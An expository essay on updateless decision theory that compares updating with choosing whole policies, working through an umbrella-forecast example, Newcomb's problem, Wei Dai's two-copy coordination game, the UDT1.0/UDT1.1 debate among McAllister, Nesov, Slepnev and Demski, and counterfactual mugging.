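# Choosing a Whole Policy or Updating First: Test Cases for Updateless Decision Theory

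## Choosing a policy and choosing an act

Decision theory is the study of how an agent with given beliefs and preferences should choose among the acts open to it. The usual rule is to maximise expected utility. For each act, the agent multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds the products, then chooses the act with the largest total. An agent that has just learned something normally updates its probabilities before doing this calculation.

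The agent could also plan before learning anything. It would decide what to do in response to each thing it might learn, choosing the plan with the highest expected utility, and later carry out the part that applies. For most everyday choices, planning and updating first lead to the same acts. They lead to different acts in a small group of problems, many of which involve someone who can predict the agent, or an agent that forgets. In these problems, the agent that updates can do worse than the planner, judged by the probabilities both started with. Defenders of updateless decision theory, a family of theories that developed on an internet forum from 2009, hold that a rational agent keeps to the best plan even in these problems.

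### An umbrella and an unreliable forecast

A commuter hears a weather forecast each morning and then decides whether to carry an umbrella. Out of 100 days, 40 are wet and 60 are dry. The forecaster predicts rain on 30 of the wet days and 10 of the dry days. The commuter values a day with the umbrella at 7 whatever the weather, a dry day without it at 10, and a wet day without it at 0.

The forecast is her observation, and carrying or leaving the umbrella is her act. Her prior is the set of probabilities she holds before hearing the forecast: 0.3 for a rain forecast followed by rain, 0.1 for a rain forecast followed by a dry day, 0.1 for a dry forecast followed by rain, and 0.5 for a dry forecast followed by a dry day. A policy is a rule that assigns an act (or a probability for each act) to every observation she might receive. Without randomisation, two forecasts and two acts give four policies.

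| Policy | From rain-forecast mornings | From dry-forecast mornings | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 0.4 × 7 = 2.8 | 0.6 × 7 = 4.2 | 7.0 |
| Never carry | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 | 0.5 × 10 = 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Follow the forecast | 2.8 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| Do the opposite | 1.0 | 4.2 | 5.2 |

Following the forecast is ex ante optimal, which means that it has the highest expected utility by the prior, before any observation.

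Suppose the commuter never draws up this table and instead updates, replacing her prior with probabilities conditional on the forecast she hears. It rains on 30 of the 40 mornings with a rain forecast, so after such a forecast she gives rain a probability of 0.75. Carrying is then worth 7 and leaving 2.5. After a dry forecast, the probability of rain is one in six, so leaving is worth about 8.3, while carrying is still worth 7. Choosing separately each morning, she follows the forecast without comparing policies.

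### Why the two methods usually agree

The agreement does not depend on these numbers. Write s for the state of the world (here, rain or no rain), o for an observation, π for a policy, π(o) for the act that the policy assigns to o, and U(s, a) for the utility of act a in state s. By the prior, the expected utility of a policy is the sum of P(s, o) × U(s, π(o)) over all pairs of state and observation. Since P(s, o) equals P(o) × P(s | o), the terms can go into groups, one for each observation:

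EU(π) = Σₒ P(o) × [ Σₛ P(s | o) × U(s, π(o)) ]

The bracket is the expected utility of the act π(o) after updating on o, and it does not depend on what the agent does on any other observation. The factor P(o) is positive and does not depend on the act, so it cannot change which act is best. An agent therefore maximizes the whole sum by maximizing each bracket, and it only needs to work out the bracket for the observation it actually gets.

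Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, cite a 1985 textbook by James Berger for the result that a decision rule that is optimal under the prior remains optimal after the data are observed. They call this property dynamic consistency, meaning that when an agent reaches a decision, it never prefers a different option from the one it would have chosen in advance.

An example by Wei Dai, whose post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) was the first statement of an updateless theory, shows the same thing from the planner's side. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent must give a probability that the next ball is red, and it earns a logarithmic score for accuracy. Dai looks for the function from the colours drawn so far to a probability that has the highest average score over all possible orders of drawing. The agent never updates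 on a draw, but the best function returns the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, just as an ordinary Bayesian would. That fraction is one half at the start and four ninths after a single red ball.

The regrouping depends on four assumptions. First, P(s, o) must stay the same whatever policy the agent adopts. If the forecaster knew the commuter's habits and issued more false alarms to people who ignore them, the weights in the sum would change with π. Second, the payoff may depend on the state and on the act the agent actually performs, but not on what the agent would have done after a different observation. Third, the agent must meet each observation at most once in any history and must not have forgotten anything by then. A driver who cannot tell whether he has already passed this junction makes the same choice twice, so π(o) enters his payoff twice. Fourth, the agent must be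 free to pair any act on one observation with any act on another.

Lim and Park build these assumptions into their model. The state alone determines the probabilities of the data, the payoff depends only on the state and the act, and a statistician who could use either of two rules may also use one on some data and the other on the rest. Their guarantee does not cover observations with prior probability zero, though this gap is harmless for most purposes. Such observations add nothing to the sum, so an ex ante optimal policy can pair them with any act, even a bad one.

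The agent also needs a single prior. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, point out that an agent's choices before and after an observation cannot conflict if it uses one probability distribution, but can if it uses a set of distributions and judges each option by its worst case. They use Peter Walley's example of a fair coin tossed twice, where the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Suppose we add a choice between a ticket that pays 10 if the second toss lands heads and a certain 4. In advance, the chance of heads on the second toss is one half however the tosses are related, so the ticket is worth 5 and the agent plans to take it. Once it has seen the first toss, it must allow for any chance of heads between 0 and 1. The ticket's worst-case value is then 0, so the agent takes the 4, whichever way the first toss landed.

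Conflicts of this kind come from the worst-case rule. For an agent that has a single prior and maximises expected utility, updating and planning can conflict only if the world responds to the policy, the payoff after one observation depends on what the agent would do after another, the agent forgets or decides several times, or some combinations of acts are unavailable to it.

### Newcomb's problem, and what an act is worth

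Once the world can depend on the agent's choice, "the expected utility of an act" no longer has one obvious meaning. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophy in 1969. A predictor (a being or mechanism that acts on a reliable forecast of what the agent does) has set out two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on choosing it, which *Cheating Death in Damascus* calls the "best indicator of good outcomes". The conditional expectation is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for taking only the opaque box and 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 for taking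 both, so an EDT agent takes only the opaque box. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The choice can't change what is in the boxes, and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever the chance that the million is there, so a CDT agent takes both.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the split to the states in a decision table, which EDT requires to be probabilistically independent of the acts and CDT requires to be causally independent of them. In both senses, the weather is independent of whether the commuter takes her umbrella, so the calculation above could ignore the difference.

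Newcomb's problem cannot show whether an agent should update. The agent gets no observation that varies across possible histories, so it has nothing to update on, and choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. A problem can distinguish updating from planning only if it has at least two possible observations.

### Three rules

Suppose the commuter has a friend who knows her habits. He gives her a present worth 5 only on mornings with a rain forecast, and only if he judges that she would have carried her umbrella had the forecast been dry. He always judges correctly. The present adds 0.4 × 5 = 2 to the value of each policy that carries the umbrella on a dry forecast. Always carrying it rises to 9.0, and doing the opposite of the forecast rises to 7.2. The other two policies stay at 7.8 and 6.0, so the best policy is now to carry the umbrella every day.

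On a dry-forecast morning no present can arrive. The commuter who updates expects 7 from carrying her umbrella and about 8.3 from leaving it at home, so she leaves it. She does this whether she follows CDT or EDT, because neither calculation includes the present once she has conditioned on the dry forecast. By her own prior, her expected payoff is 7.8, when she could have had 9.0.

We can now compare three rules for an agent that has just observed o. E is the expected value of the utility U, and the terms after the vertical bar are what the agent supposes when calculating it.

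- Update, then choose the best act: do the act a that maximises E[ U | o, a ].
- UDT1.0, Dai's original theory: do the act a that maximises E[ U | the agent does a on o ].
- UDT1.1, his corrected theory: find the policy π* that maximises E[ U | the agent follows π ], then do π*(o).

The top line is the EDT version. Under CDT, the agent supposes that it brings a about instead of treating a as evidence. In UDT1.0, the observation o identifies which choice the agent is making, but the agent keeps its prior probabilities and includes histories in which o never occurs when it calculates the expectation.

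McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, formalises both UDT1.0 and UDT1.1. A UDT1.0 agent that receives input X picks the output Y that maximises the sum of M(X, Y, E) × U(E) over all histories E, where M(X, Y, E) is the probability it assigns to E supposing it returns Y on X. For UDT1.1, McAllister replaces the pair X and Y with a complete mapping f from inputs to outputs. The agent can then choose f before any input arrives, and afterwards it only has to look up its output.

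Suppose that a commuter using UDT1.0 expects to carry her umbrella on rain-forecast mornings. Without the friend, carrying it on a dry-forecast morning gives 4.2 + 2.8 = 7.0 over the whole prior and leaving it gives 5.0 + 2.8 = 7.8, so she leaves it. The 2.8 from rain-forecast mornings appears in both totals. In *Another attempt to explain UDT*, the pseudonymous forum writer cousin_it (2010) used the same reasoning to explain why an agent that never updates mostly behaves as if it did. Histories in which the agent has different information "only add a constant term" to the comparison. With the friend's present, that term is no longer constant. Carrying the umbrella on a dry-forecast morning now raises the yield of the rain-forecast mornings from 2.8 to 4.8, so the totals become 9.0 for carrying and 7.8 for leaving, and she carries it.

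UDT1.0 needed an assumption there about what she does on rain-forecast mornings, but in this problem the assumption doesn't affect the choice. If she expected to leave the umbrella on those mornings, the totals would be 7.2 and 6.0, and carrying it on dry-forecast mornings would still win by 1.2. Expected utility is still the sum of one part that depends on her rain-forecast act and one that depends on her dry-forecast act. Updating fails because the dry-forecast part includes gains that arrive on other mornings. When the payoff depends on the combination of the two acts, expected utility can't be split this way, and UDT1.0 can choose a poor policy, which is the defect that led Dai to UDT1.1.

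### Whether to update, and what to choose

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use "policy selection" for any theory on which the agent searches over mappings from observations to acts. They call such theories updateless because the agent picks its policy before it updates. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Updateless decision theories* has a similar definition. These definitions conflate two separate questions. One is whether the agent evaluates its options with prior or updated probabilities. The other is whether those options are acts for the observation in hand or rules for every observation. Either set of probabilities can be used with either kind of option.

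| | Compares single acts | Compares whole policies |
|---|---|---|
| Updates first | CDT and EDT in their usual form | Conditions on the observation, ranks complete policies by the new probabilities, then acts on the best |
| Keeps the prior | UDT1.0 | UDT1.1 |

The top right cell shows that searching over policies does not by itself produce updateless behaviour. On a dry-forecast morning, a commuter of this type discards every history with a rain forecast before ranking the four policies. "Always carry" scores 7 and "follow the forecast" scores about 8.3, so she leaves the umbrella, as an ordinary updater would. She differs from the ordinary updater only when what she would do after other observations affects the remaining histories. This could happen if someone with exactly her habits heard a different forecast in another town on the same day and the two shared the proceeds.

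UDT1.0, in the bottom left cell, has its own technical difficulty. The post *Conditioning on Conditionals* describes an updateless EDT agent that does not select policies. The agent has to condition on taking an act given its observation, without conditioning on the observation itself, and it is unclear what that conditional should be. The logician's "if" doesn't work, because in that sense "if the forecast is dry, I carry" only rules out mornings when the forecast is dry and she leaves the umbrella. If she thought she was equally likely to carry or leave it on dry-forecast mornings, conditioning on that statement would remove half of those mornings and lower the probability of a dry forecast from 0.6 to about 0.43, even though her choice does not affect the forecast.

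Soares and Fallenstein argue for the bottom right cell on the grounds that an agent that selects policies can always act as if it were conditioning on its observations, but the reverse is not always possible. They conclude that the policy selector does better wherever the two differ. This is hard to dispute if the prior is the measure, since the policy selector has already considered whatever policy the updating agent ends up following. But the prior may not be the right measure for an agent that has since learned more, and critics of updateless theory focus on this objection.

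Neither question settles what an agent should count as following from its choice, which is where CDT and EDT disagree over Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist can select policies too. In Dai's theory, which differs from both, the agent is an algorithm that considers what would follow if it returned one output rather than another, including the effects on any other computation that must give the same answer. Soares and Fallenstein treat this idea as separate from policy selection and report that nobody had yet found a fully satisfactory way to formalise it.

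### Where updateless theory came from

The idea of choosing a rule in advance is much older than the name "updateless decision theory". Lim and Park start from Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory of 1950, in which the statistician chooses, before seeing any data, how to act on each possible set of data. Soares and Fallenstein name two forerunners in philosophy: David Gauthier argued for choosing among whole policies in 1994, and in 2004 Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne applied the idea to a problem with infinitely many decisions. Soares and Fallenstein also mention a procedure close to Dai's that Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010.

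The updateless theories come from LessWrong, the forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in February 2009. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov posted *Counterfactual Mugging* there on 19 March 2009. Nesov described a request for money that looks absurd after a coin toss and attractive before it, and asked whether an agent that pays for a "only counterfactual benefit" is winning. Dai's post followed on 13 August. Yudkowsky had been discussing a "timeless" decision theory without publishing it, and Dai set out to combine ideas from the forum with some of his own. In his design, a program receives all its memories and sensory data as one input. It then looks for the output with the best consequences across every world-program it cares about, without ever revising the weights on those worlds. Dai later added the name "updateless decision theory" to the post in a note.

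A comment under Dai's post had already described the idea in terms of policies. The agent imagines that its creator had time to write an enormous table of the best output for every possible input, then returns the entry for the input it received. Dai had assumed that an agent choosing one output at a time would arrive at the same table. In February 2010 he published a counterexample, along with UDT1.1. The forum's entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* credits Dai with inventing the theory, while Arbital credits both Dai and Nesov.

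## Two copies that must give different answers

Wei Dai's counterexample of February 2010 is a game for two players with identical minds. Omega, the forum's stock character for a reliable predictor, tells an agent that it has just copied the agent. One copy has the number 1 and the other has 2. Each copy sees only its own number and must answer A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their answers differ and nothing if they match.

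The two copies run the same program and want the same outcome. The number is the observation, and S(1) and S(2) are the answers that a policy S gives to the two numbers.

| Policy | S(1) | S(2) | Payoff to each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |
| A on 1, B on 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B on 1, A on 2 | B | A | $10 |

Anyone choosing from this table takes one of the last two rows. A UDT1.0 agent may end up in one of the first two.

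### One answer at a time

A UDT1.0 agent that receives the number 1 compares two suppositions, S(1) = A and S(1) = B. The payoff also depends on S(2), so the agent has to work out what S(2) would be under each supposition. It cannot look this up, because S(2) is the result of applying the same reasoning it is still carrying out to the number 2.

Dai argued from symmetry. Suppose S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. Nothing in the game distinguishes the labels A and B, so S(1) = B must imply S(2) = B. Both answers then lead to $0, even though the agent could have won the game.

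Suppose instead that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By the same symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A, so copy 1 expects $10 from either answer. It is indifferent and may as well say A. Copy 2 reasons the same way, breaks the tie the same way, and also says A. Both copies get nothing, though each expected $10.

Alternatively, the answer on 1 may carry no information about the answer on 2. Let q be the probability the agent assigns to S(2) = A. Answering A on 1 is then worth 10(1 − q) and answering B is worth 10q. The rules give no reason to set q at anything but one half, so both answers are worth $5. This is another tie, and a program that breaks ties alphabetically will again answer A both times.

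The trouble here comes entirely from comparing single acts. The agent never updated, and updating would not have made things worse, because both copies exist in every possible history and learning "my number is 1" rules out none of those histories. An agent that updated first and then ranked whole policies would compare the same four rows and win. In the case of the friend with the umbrella present, by contrast, UDT1.0 did well and updating did badly.

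### Stuck at one half

Suppose the agent can randomise. Let p be the chance that it answers A on 1 and q the chance that it answers A on 2, with independent draws. The answers differ if the first is A and the second B, or the reverse, so the expected payoff to each copy is

10[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

which is the same as 10[q + p(1 − 2q)]. For a fixed q this is a straight line in p, with slope 10(1 − 2q). At q = 1/2 the slope is zero, and the payoff is $5 whatever the agent does on 1. The formula treats p and q alike, so at p = 1/2 the payoff is also $5 whatever the agent does on 2. The policy p = q = 1/2 is therefore locally optimal: no change on one number improves it while the other stays fixed. It is worth half as much as the best policy.

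Changing both chances in opposite directions raises the payoff. With p = 1/2 + d and q = 1/2 − d, the payoff is 5 + 20d², which reaches $10 at d = 1/2. If both chances move in the same direction by d, the payoff is 5 − 20d², which falls to $0 at d = 1/2. The midpoint is therefore a saddle point, but an agent that varies one answer at a time finds no improvement there because the payoff stays at $5. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) uses the same kind of test, with the policy at all other observations held fixed, in a general theorem about which policies a causal decision theorist can settle on.

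The two answers tie only when q is exactly one half. If the agent thinks q is 0.49, answering A on 1 is worth $5.10 and answering B is worth $4.90, so it says A. But this helps only if the other copy says B. If each copy thinks the other is slightly less likely to say A than B, both say A and get nothing.

Dai's argument leads to "always A", which is not even locally optimal, because changing the answer on either number alone would raise the payoff from $0 to $10. An agent can only end up there if it is wrong or unsure about its answer on the other number, whereas an agent at p = q = 1/2 can have perfectly accurate beliefs and still see no reason to change.

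### Choosing the whole table entry by entry, or all at once

In UDT1.1, Dai's repair, the agent compares the four policies before it looks at its number. They are worth $0, $0, $10 and $10. (The number of policies grows exponentially with the number of observations.) The agent is indifferent between the last two, so it takes, for example, the one that comes first in its list, "A on 1, B on 2". Both copies make the same search and choose the same policy, so the copy with 1 answers A and the copy with 2 answers B.

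The tie is now between policies, and any tie-breaking rule works as long as both copies use the same one. If copy 1 chose "A on 1, B on 2" and copy 2 chose "B on 1, A on 2", both would answer A and again get $0. Dai called the fix straightforward for agents with the same source code and the same preferences, and it depends on both conditions.

Dai also described a harder game for two agents that are alike except in what they want. Each chooses C or D. If both choose the same letter, both get 0. If they choose different letters, the one that chose D gets 5 and the other gets 4. No policy is best for both agents, so UDT1.1 has no best policy to find. Dai took this as a sign that reasoning about which computations correlate with one's own might never be enough to produce fair outcomes among agents in general, since it had already failed for two copies with a common goal.

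### A coin, and $10 or $20

UDT1.0 can have trouble even when there is a single best policy. In Dai's game two policies tie for best, but a second example, from the forum's encyclopedia entry on updateless theory, has no such tie. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way. If the two choices differ, the agent gets nothing.

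An agent that takes $20 on both heads and tails gets $20, one that takes $10 on both gets $10, and one that takes different amounts gets $0. Suppose an agent using UDT1.0 sees heads and believes, with probability r, that it would take the $20 on tails. Taking the $20 is worth 20r and taking the $10 is worth 10(1 − r), so it takes the $10 whenever r is below one third. If it is sure it would take $10 on tails, it therefore takes $10 on heads. By the same reasoning, if it had seen tails and was sure it would take $10 on heads, it would take $10 on tails. Both beliefs are then true, and each choice is the best reply to the other.

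Without randomisation there are two stable policies, and UDT1.0 can settle on the worse one. Randomisation adds a third, taking the $20 one time in three on each face, which is also locally optimal and yields about $6.67. A UDT1.1 agent compares the payoffs of the four non-random policies, which are $20, $10, $0 and $0, and takes the $20. As in Dai's game, updating doesn't affect the comparison, because the payoff is the same whichever way the coin lands and so the weights on heads and tails don't matter.

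The two games require different things of a UDT1.0 agent's assumptions about its other output. The table gives the value of the agent's two options under four assumptions.

| Assumption about the other output | Dai's game: answer A / answer B | Coin game: take $10 / take $20 |
|---|---|---|
| It will be the same as this one | $0 / $0 | $10 / $20 |
| It will be the opposite of this one | $10 / $10 | $0 / $0 |
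| Even chances, whatever this one is | $5 / $5 | $5 / $10 |
| It is already fixed, at A or at $10 | $0 / $10 | $10 / $0 |

Assuming that both answers are the same gives the best result in the coin game but guarantees failure in Dai's. Of the four assumptions, only the last gives the agent a reason to prefer one option over the other in Dai's game, and in the coin game it leads the agent to take the smaller sum. A UDT1.0 agent would need a way to find the right assumption for each game, which UDT1.0 does not include.

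### McAllister's defence of UDT1.0

Tyrrell McAllister, who published a formalisation of both theories the following year, denied that Dai's game refutes UDT1.0. UDT1.0 does not specify how the agent arrives at M, the probabilities it gives to histories supposing that it returns a certain output. McAllister chose probabilities that make the agent win.

On input 1, his agent is certain that answering A would lead to a history in which one copy answers A and the other B, and that answering B would lead to one in which both answer B. The first history pays the two copies $20 in total and the second pays $0, so the agent answers A. On input 2, it is certain that answering A would lead to two As and that answering B would lead to one A and one B, so it answers B. Each copy treats the other's answer as settled and replies to it correctly. McAllister added that these beliefs are sensible as counterfactuals.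 If someone forced the first copy to say B, the second would still say B, and the payoff would be $0.

Vladimir Nesov called this cheating. McAllister had picked the winning policy himself and then written beliefs that led to it. One could use the same method to show that a UDT1.0 agent makes the best or worst choice in any problem.

McAllister then tried to derive the beliefs instead of choosing them. He imposed three conditions, none of them about winning. The agent must be certain which history each output would produce. It must actually get the payoff it expects. And if someone forcibly changed a single output, the resulting history must be the one the agent had predicted for the new output. He checked the possible functions M case by case and found that only two meet these conditions. One leads to "A on 1, B on 2" and the other to "B on 1, A on 2", so every agent that meets them wins.

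This is a better answer than the first, but any locally optimal policy without randomisation meets its three conditions. They require only that the agent know its other output, hold it fixed, and reply to it as well as possible. In Dai's game, both such policies happen to be the best ones. But in the coin game, an agent that takes $10 on both faces also meets the conditions, because it is certain, it gets the $10 it expects, and it is right that switching on one face alone would leave it with nothing. McAllister was not optimistic that his conditions would be enough in general.

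Nesov also objected that, even in Dai's game, the two surviving sets of beliefs are mirror images, so the agent has no grounds for being certain of one rather than the other. McAllister suggested that whoever builds the agent could use an arbitrary rule, such as alphabetical order. Nesov replied that nobody gets to pick M for a particular game, because M is supposed to be the output of a general procedure for reasoning about mathematical facts. Where the facts are unclear, that procedure should return uncertainty, perhaps with a slight tilt one way that would be enough to decide between the two. If there is no tilt, the agent's probability is again one half.

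McAllister was right that UDT1.0, as written, does not forbid his M. But Dai, who agreed that one can obviously find the right decision, had asked whether an agent could find it by considering logical correlations alone. An M that already contains the other copy's answer does not show that it could.

### Picking an equilibrium or reaching one

Years later, two other writers on the forum, Vladimir Slepnev (who posts as cousin_it) and Abram Demski, disagreed about what UDT1.1 had added. Their argument used Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. When the players are copies that share a payoff and each receive a different observation, an equilibrium is the same thing as a locally optimal policy.

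Demski sees UDT1.1 as a way to select among equilibria. The best policy is always an equilibrium of the game between the copies, but an agent that chooses separately for each observation may end up in a worse equilibrium. Searching over policies avoids this. Slepnev thought equilibrium selection and UDT1.1 were separate matters, and offered a pair of games to show it.

In both games Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. In the first game, both win $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. There are two equilibria without randomisation, one better than the other, and Slepnev held that UDT1.0 is enough to find the better one. In the second game, the experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. Both win $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing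 if neither does. Obeying is best whatever the other player does, so there is only one equilibrium, and Slepnev held that UDT1.0 can't reach it.

This follows from what Slepnev meant by UDT1.0, which is an agent that acts on proofs. When it receives an observation, it looks for provable statements of the form "if every instance of me that receives this observation does this act, the utility is such and such". In the first game, Alice and Bob have the same information, so "if we all press button 2, we win $200" is easy to prove. In the obedience game, Alice may hear "press 1" while Bob hears "press 2". A statement about everyone who hears "press 1" then fixes only Alice's act, which isn't enough to determine the payoff. An agent using UDT1.1 instead looks for statements about complete mappings from observations to acts, and it can prove "if we all do as we are told, we win $500".

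Demski had in mind an agent that assigns probabilities to its other outputs, and could not see why the obedience game should trouble it. He said obeying is better unless the agent believes that its own obedience makes the other's less likely. Given the payoffs, even that belief would not make disobeying better. If the instructions differ and the other player obeys with probability r, whatever the agent does, obeying is worth 100 + 400r dollars and disobeying is worth 100r dollars. With perfect negative correlation, where the other player obeys exactly when the agent disobeys, each choice is worth $100. Any weaker correlation leaves obeying ahead.

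Demski was no more convinced by the first game. A UDT1.0 agent may well press button 2, but only if it believes that the other player's press is correlated with its own, and no mechanism in the theory would reliably give it that belief. This game's payoffs are ten times those of the coin game. If the agent treats the other player's press as independent and thinks the chance that it will be button 2 is less than one in three, it presses button 1.

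Slepnev's proof-based agent solves the button game but not the coin game. The games differ only in that the two choices in the coin game follow different observations, which supports his account of the repair as a fix to how UDT1.0 handles observations. For an agent that reasons with probabilities, the coin game fits Demski's account because two stable policies are within reach and the search over policies picks the better one. Slepnev acknowledged that the distinction might become less clear once probabilities replace proofs, and that nobody could say how much less without a formal theory of how an agent assigns probabilities.

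In another of his examples, he changed Dai's game so that both copies prefer "A on 1, B on 2" to the reverse. This removes the tie for the best policy, but his proof-based UDT1.0 agent still fails. An agent that uses probabilities can succeed if the payoffs are $12 and $10 and it considers A and B equally likely as its other output. On 1, it expects $6 from answering A and $5 from answering B, while on 2, it expects $5 from A and $6 from B. It therefore gives the right pair of answers without comparing policies.

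### Conditioning on an act and conditioning on a policy

For an agent that has received the number 1 in Dai's game, UDT1.0 and UDT1.1 respectively compare expectations such as these:

E[U | S(1) = A] = 10 × P(S(2) = B | S(1) = A)

E[U | S(1) = A and S(2) = B] = 10

The value of an act depends on what the agent believes about the answer it gives as the other copy, but evaluating a policy doesn't require this belief because conditioning on the policy already includes that answer.

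Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, found the same choice in a setting where one agent makes a series of decisions. At each step the agent acts and then receives a percept, an observation that carries some utility. A hidden state of the world may influence both its percepts and its acts. An EDT agent treats its own behaviour as evidence about this state, and Everitt and colleagues show that it can naturally do so either by conditioning on the next act alone or by conditioning on its entire policy for the steps ahead.

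The value of an act can depend on whether an agent conditions on that act alone or on a whole plan. Suppose half of all agents carry a hidden trait worth 100 to them. There are two steps, and agents learn nothing between them. At each step, carriers choose A over B nine times in ten, and the others choose A one time in ten. An agent that conditions only on choosing A now gives itself a 90% chance of having the trait, so it values A at 90. An agent that conditions on the plan "A now, A next" puts the chance at 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%, so it values choosing A now at about 99. If the plan is "A now, B next", the two pieces of evidence cancel and the chance is 50%, so it values the same first act at 50.

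Everitt and colleagues find only one sequential extension of CDT, because in their causal model, supposing that one brings about an act means deleting the link from the hidden state to that act. Neither that act nor later acts then carry evidence about the state, so the trait keeps its probability of one half whether the agent intervenes on one step or on all of them.

Conditioning on a policy in their sense does not make an agent updateless, because both of their EDT agents start from the history so far and the policy covers only what remains. UDT1.1 keeps the prior and conditions on a mapping that also covers observations the agent did not get. Dai's game also doesn't fit their model as it stands, since an agent in that model remembers what it has done and could give the other answer the second time.

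### Did later theories drop the repair?

Slepnev found it mystifying that functional decision theory (FDT) and anthropic decision theory, both published after UDT1.1, went back to having agents choose single acts.

The remark about FDT is correct for the printed formula. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) have the agent ask which output of its decision function would be best, and their definition maximises over acts for the observation received. The observation determines which of the function's outputs the agent supposes to be different, but the agent does not condition on it. A UDT1.0 agent uses an observation in the same way, and the same gap remains. To play Dai's game, the agent needs to know how its output on 2 depends on its output on 1. The formula takes a graph of such dependencies as given, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out that graph is perhaps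 the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

But in a footnote to the same paper, its authors say that they prefer a version in which the agent chooses among policies, and that this matters in "certain multi-agent dilemmas", though not in any that they discuss. They left the idea out of the formula because their examples did not need it, not because they had abandoned it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) also notes that FDT as presented selects an act, but treats it as selecting a whole decision rule for simplicity. This simplification is harmless for Newcomb's problem but would hide the whole difficulty in Dai's.

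The omission has misled readers. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* considers games in which a player is cloned before being assigned a role. It argues that an agent that knew such a game was coming would turn itself into a UDT agent rather than an FDT agent. Its author later added that the argument applies to the formula in the paper but not necessarily to the preferred version, in which the agent would choose for both roles at once.

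Soares has said in the forum's discussions that every case he knows of that needs the repair involves some coordination between several agents. He added that much of what he and others used to credit to policy selection comes from not updating. The case of the friend with the umbrella present supports this second claim, since UDT1.0 handles it. The coin game fits the first claim less clearly. It has one agent and one simulation of that agent, so it involves coordination between agents only if the simulation counts as an agent.

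Anthropic decision theory is Stuart Armstrong's proposal for agents that may exist in several copies. An agent assumes that its decision is linked to those of similar agents and chooses the act that does best given that link. Here too the agent searches over acts, as Slepnev said, and it must rely on the link for whatever it needs to know about the other copies' choices.

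## Counterfactual mugging: paying after a lost coin toss

Updating did no harm in the games with two copies or two faces of a coin, because what the agent learned had no bearing on its payoff. In counterfactual mugging, the agent learns that it has lost a bet. Omega, the reliable predictor, has tossed a fair coin and tells the agent that it landed tails. Omega now asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails.

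In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov ruled out the easy reasons for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on the choice. The agent first heard of the game after the toss, so it could not have committed to paying beforehand. Readers who believe in the many worlds of quantum mechanics might hope that other versions of them are collecting $10,000, so Nesov stipulated in a postscript that the coin lands the same way in nearly all of those worlds.

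| Policy | If tails | If heads | Expected utility by the prior | Value after seeing tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the coin toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, but once the agent knows the coin landed tails, paying only loses $100. The two values differ because the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails.

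The table uses the prior of someone who doesn't know how the coin will land. Since the coin is deterministic, someone who knew its exact motion would have given tails a probability close to one, and under that prior the expected value of paying is about −$100. So even an updateless agent pays only if it started out not knowing the result. It is harder to say how much ignorance the agent should keep when a mathematical fact replaces the coin.

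### What each procedure does

A CDT agent that updates on seeing tails compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. An EDT agent that updates also refuses, although it takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem, where its choice is evidence about the money it is about to receive. In the mugging, paying is strong evidence that Omega would have given the agent $10,000 on heads, but the agent now assigns heads a probability of zero, so this evidence adds nothing to the value of paying.

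The forum's old wiki entry, also called *Counterfactual Mugging*, mentions Yudkowsky's argument that an agent should pay if the game recurs, because paying now raises its chance of winning $10,000 in the next round. According to the entry, paying in that case also seems right under CDT. The payment is then an ordinary investment in future rounds, so the argument doesn't apply to Nesov's deal, which happens only once.

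UDT1.0 pays the $100. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai wrote the case as a short program, described here with his heads and tails swapped to match Nesov's. The agent starts with $100. On tails, the program runs the agent's decision algorithm and deducts $100 if the output is "give $100". On heads, it runs Omega's prediction of that output and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". An agent that gives the money ends with $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses ends with $100 either way, so the difference is again $4,950.

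In this comparison, the value of the heads run varies with the agent's output, because Omega's prediction depends on that output. In cousin_it's explanation, the decision affects both branches, which keep their equal weights, and learning that the coin landed tails changes nothing.

UDT1.1 compares the two policies in the table and also pays. The two versions of the theory agree because the agent has a choice to make after only one of the possible observations, so it doesn't need to coordinate that choice with another.

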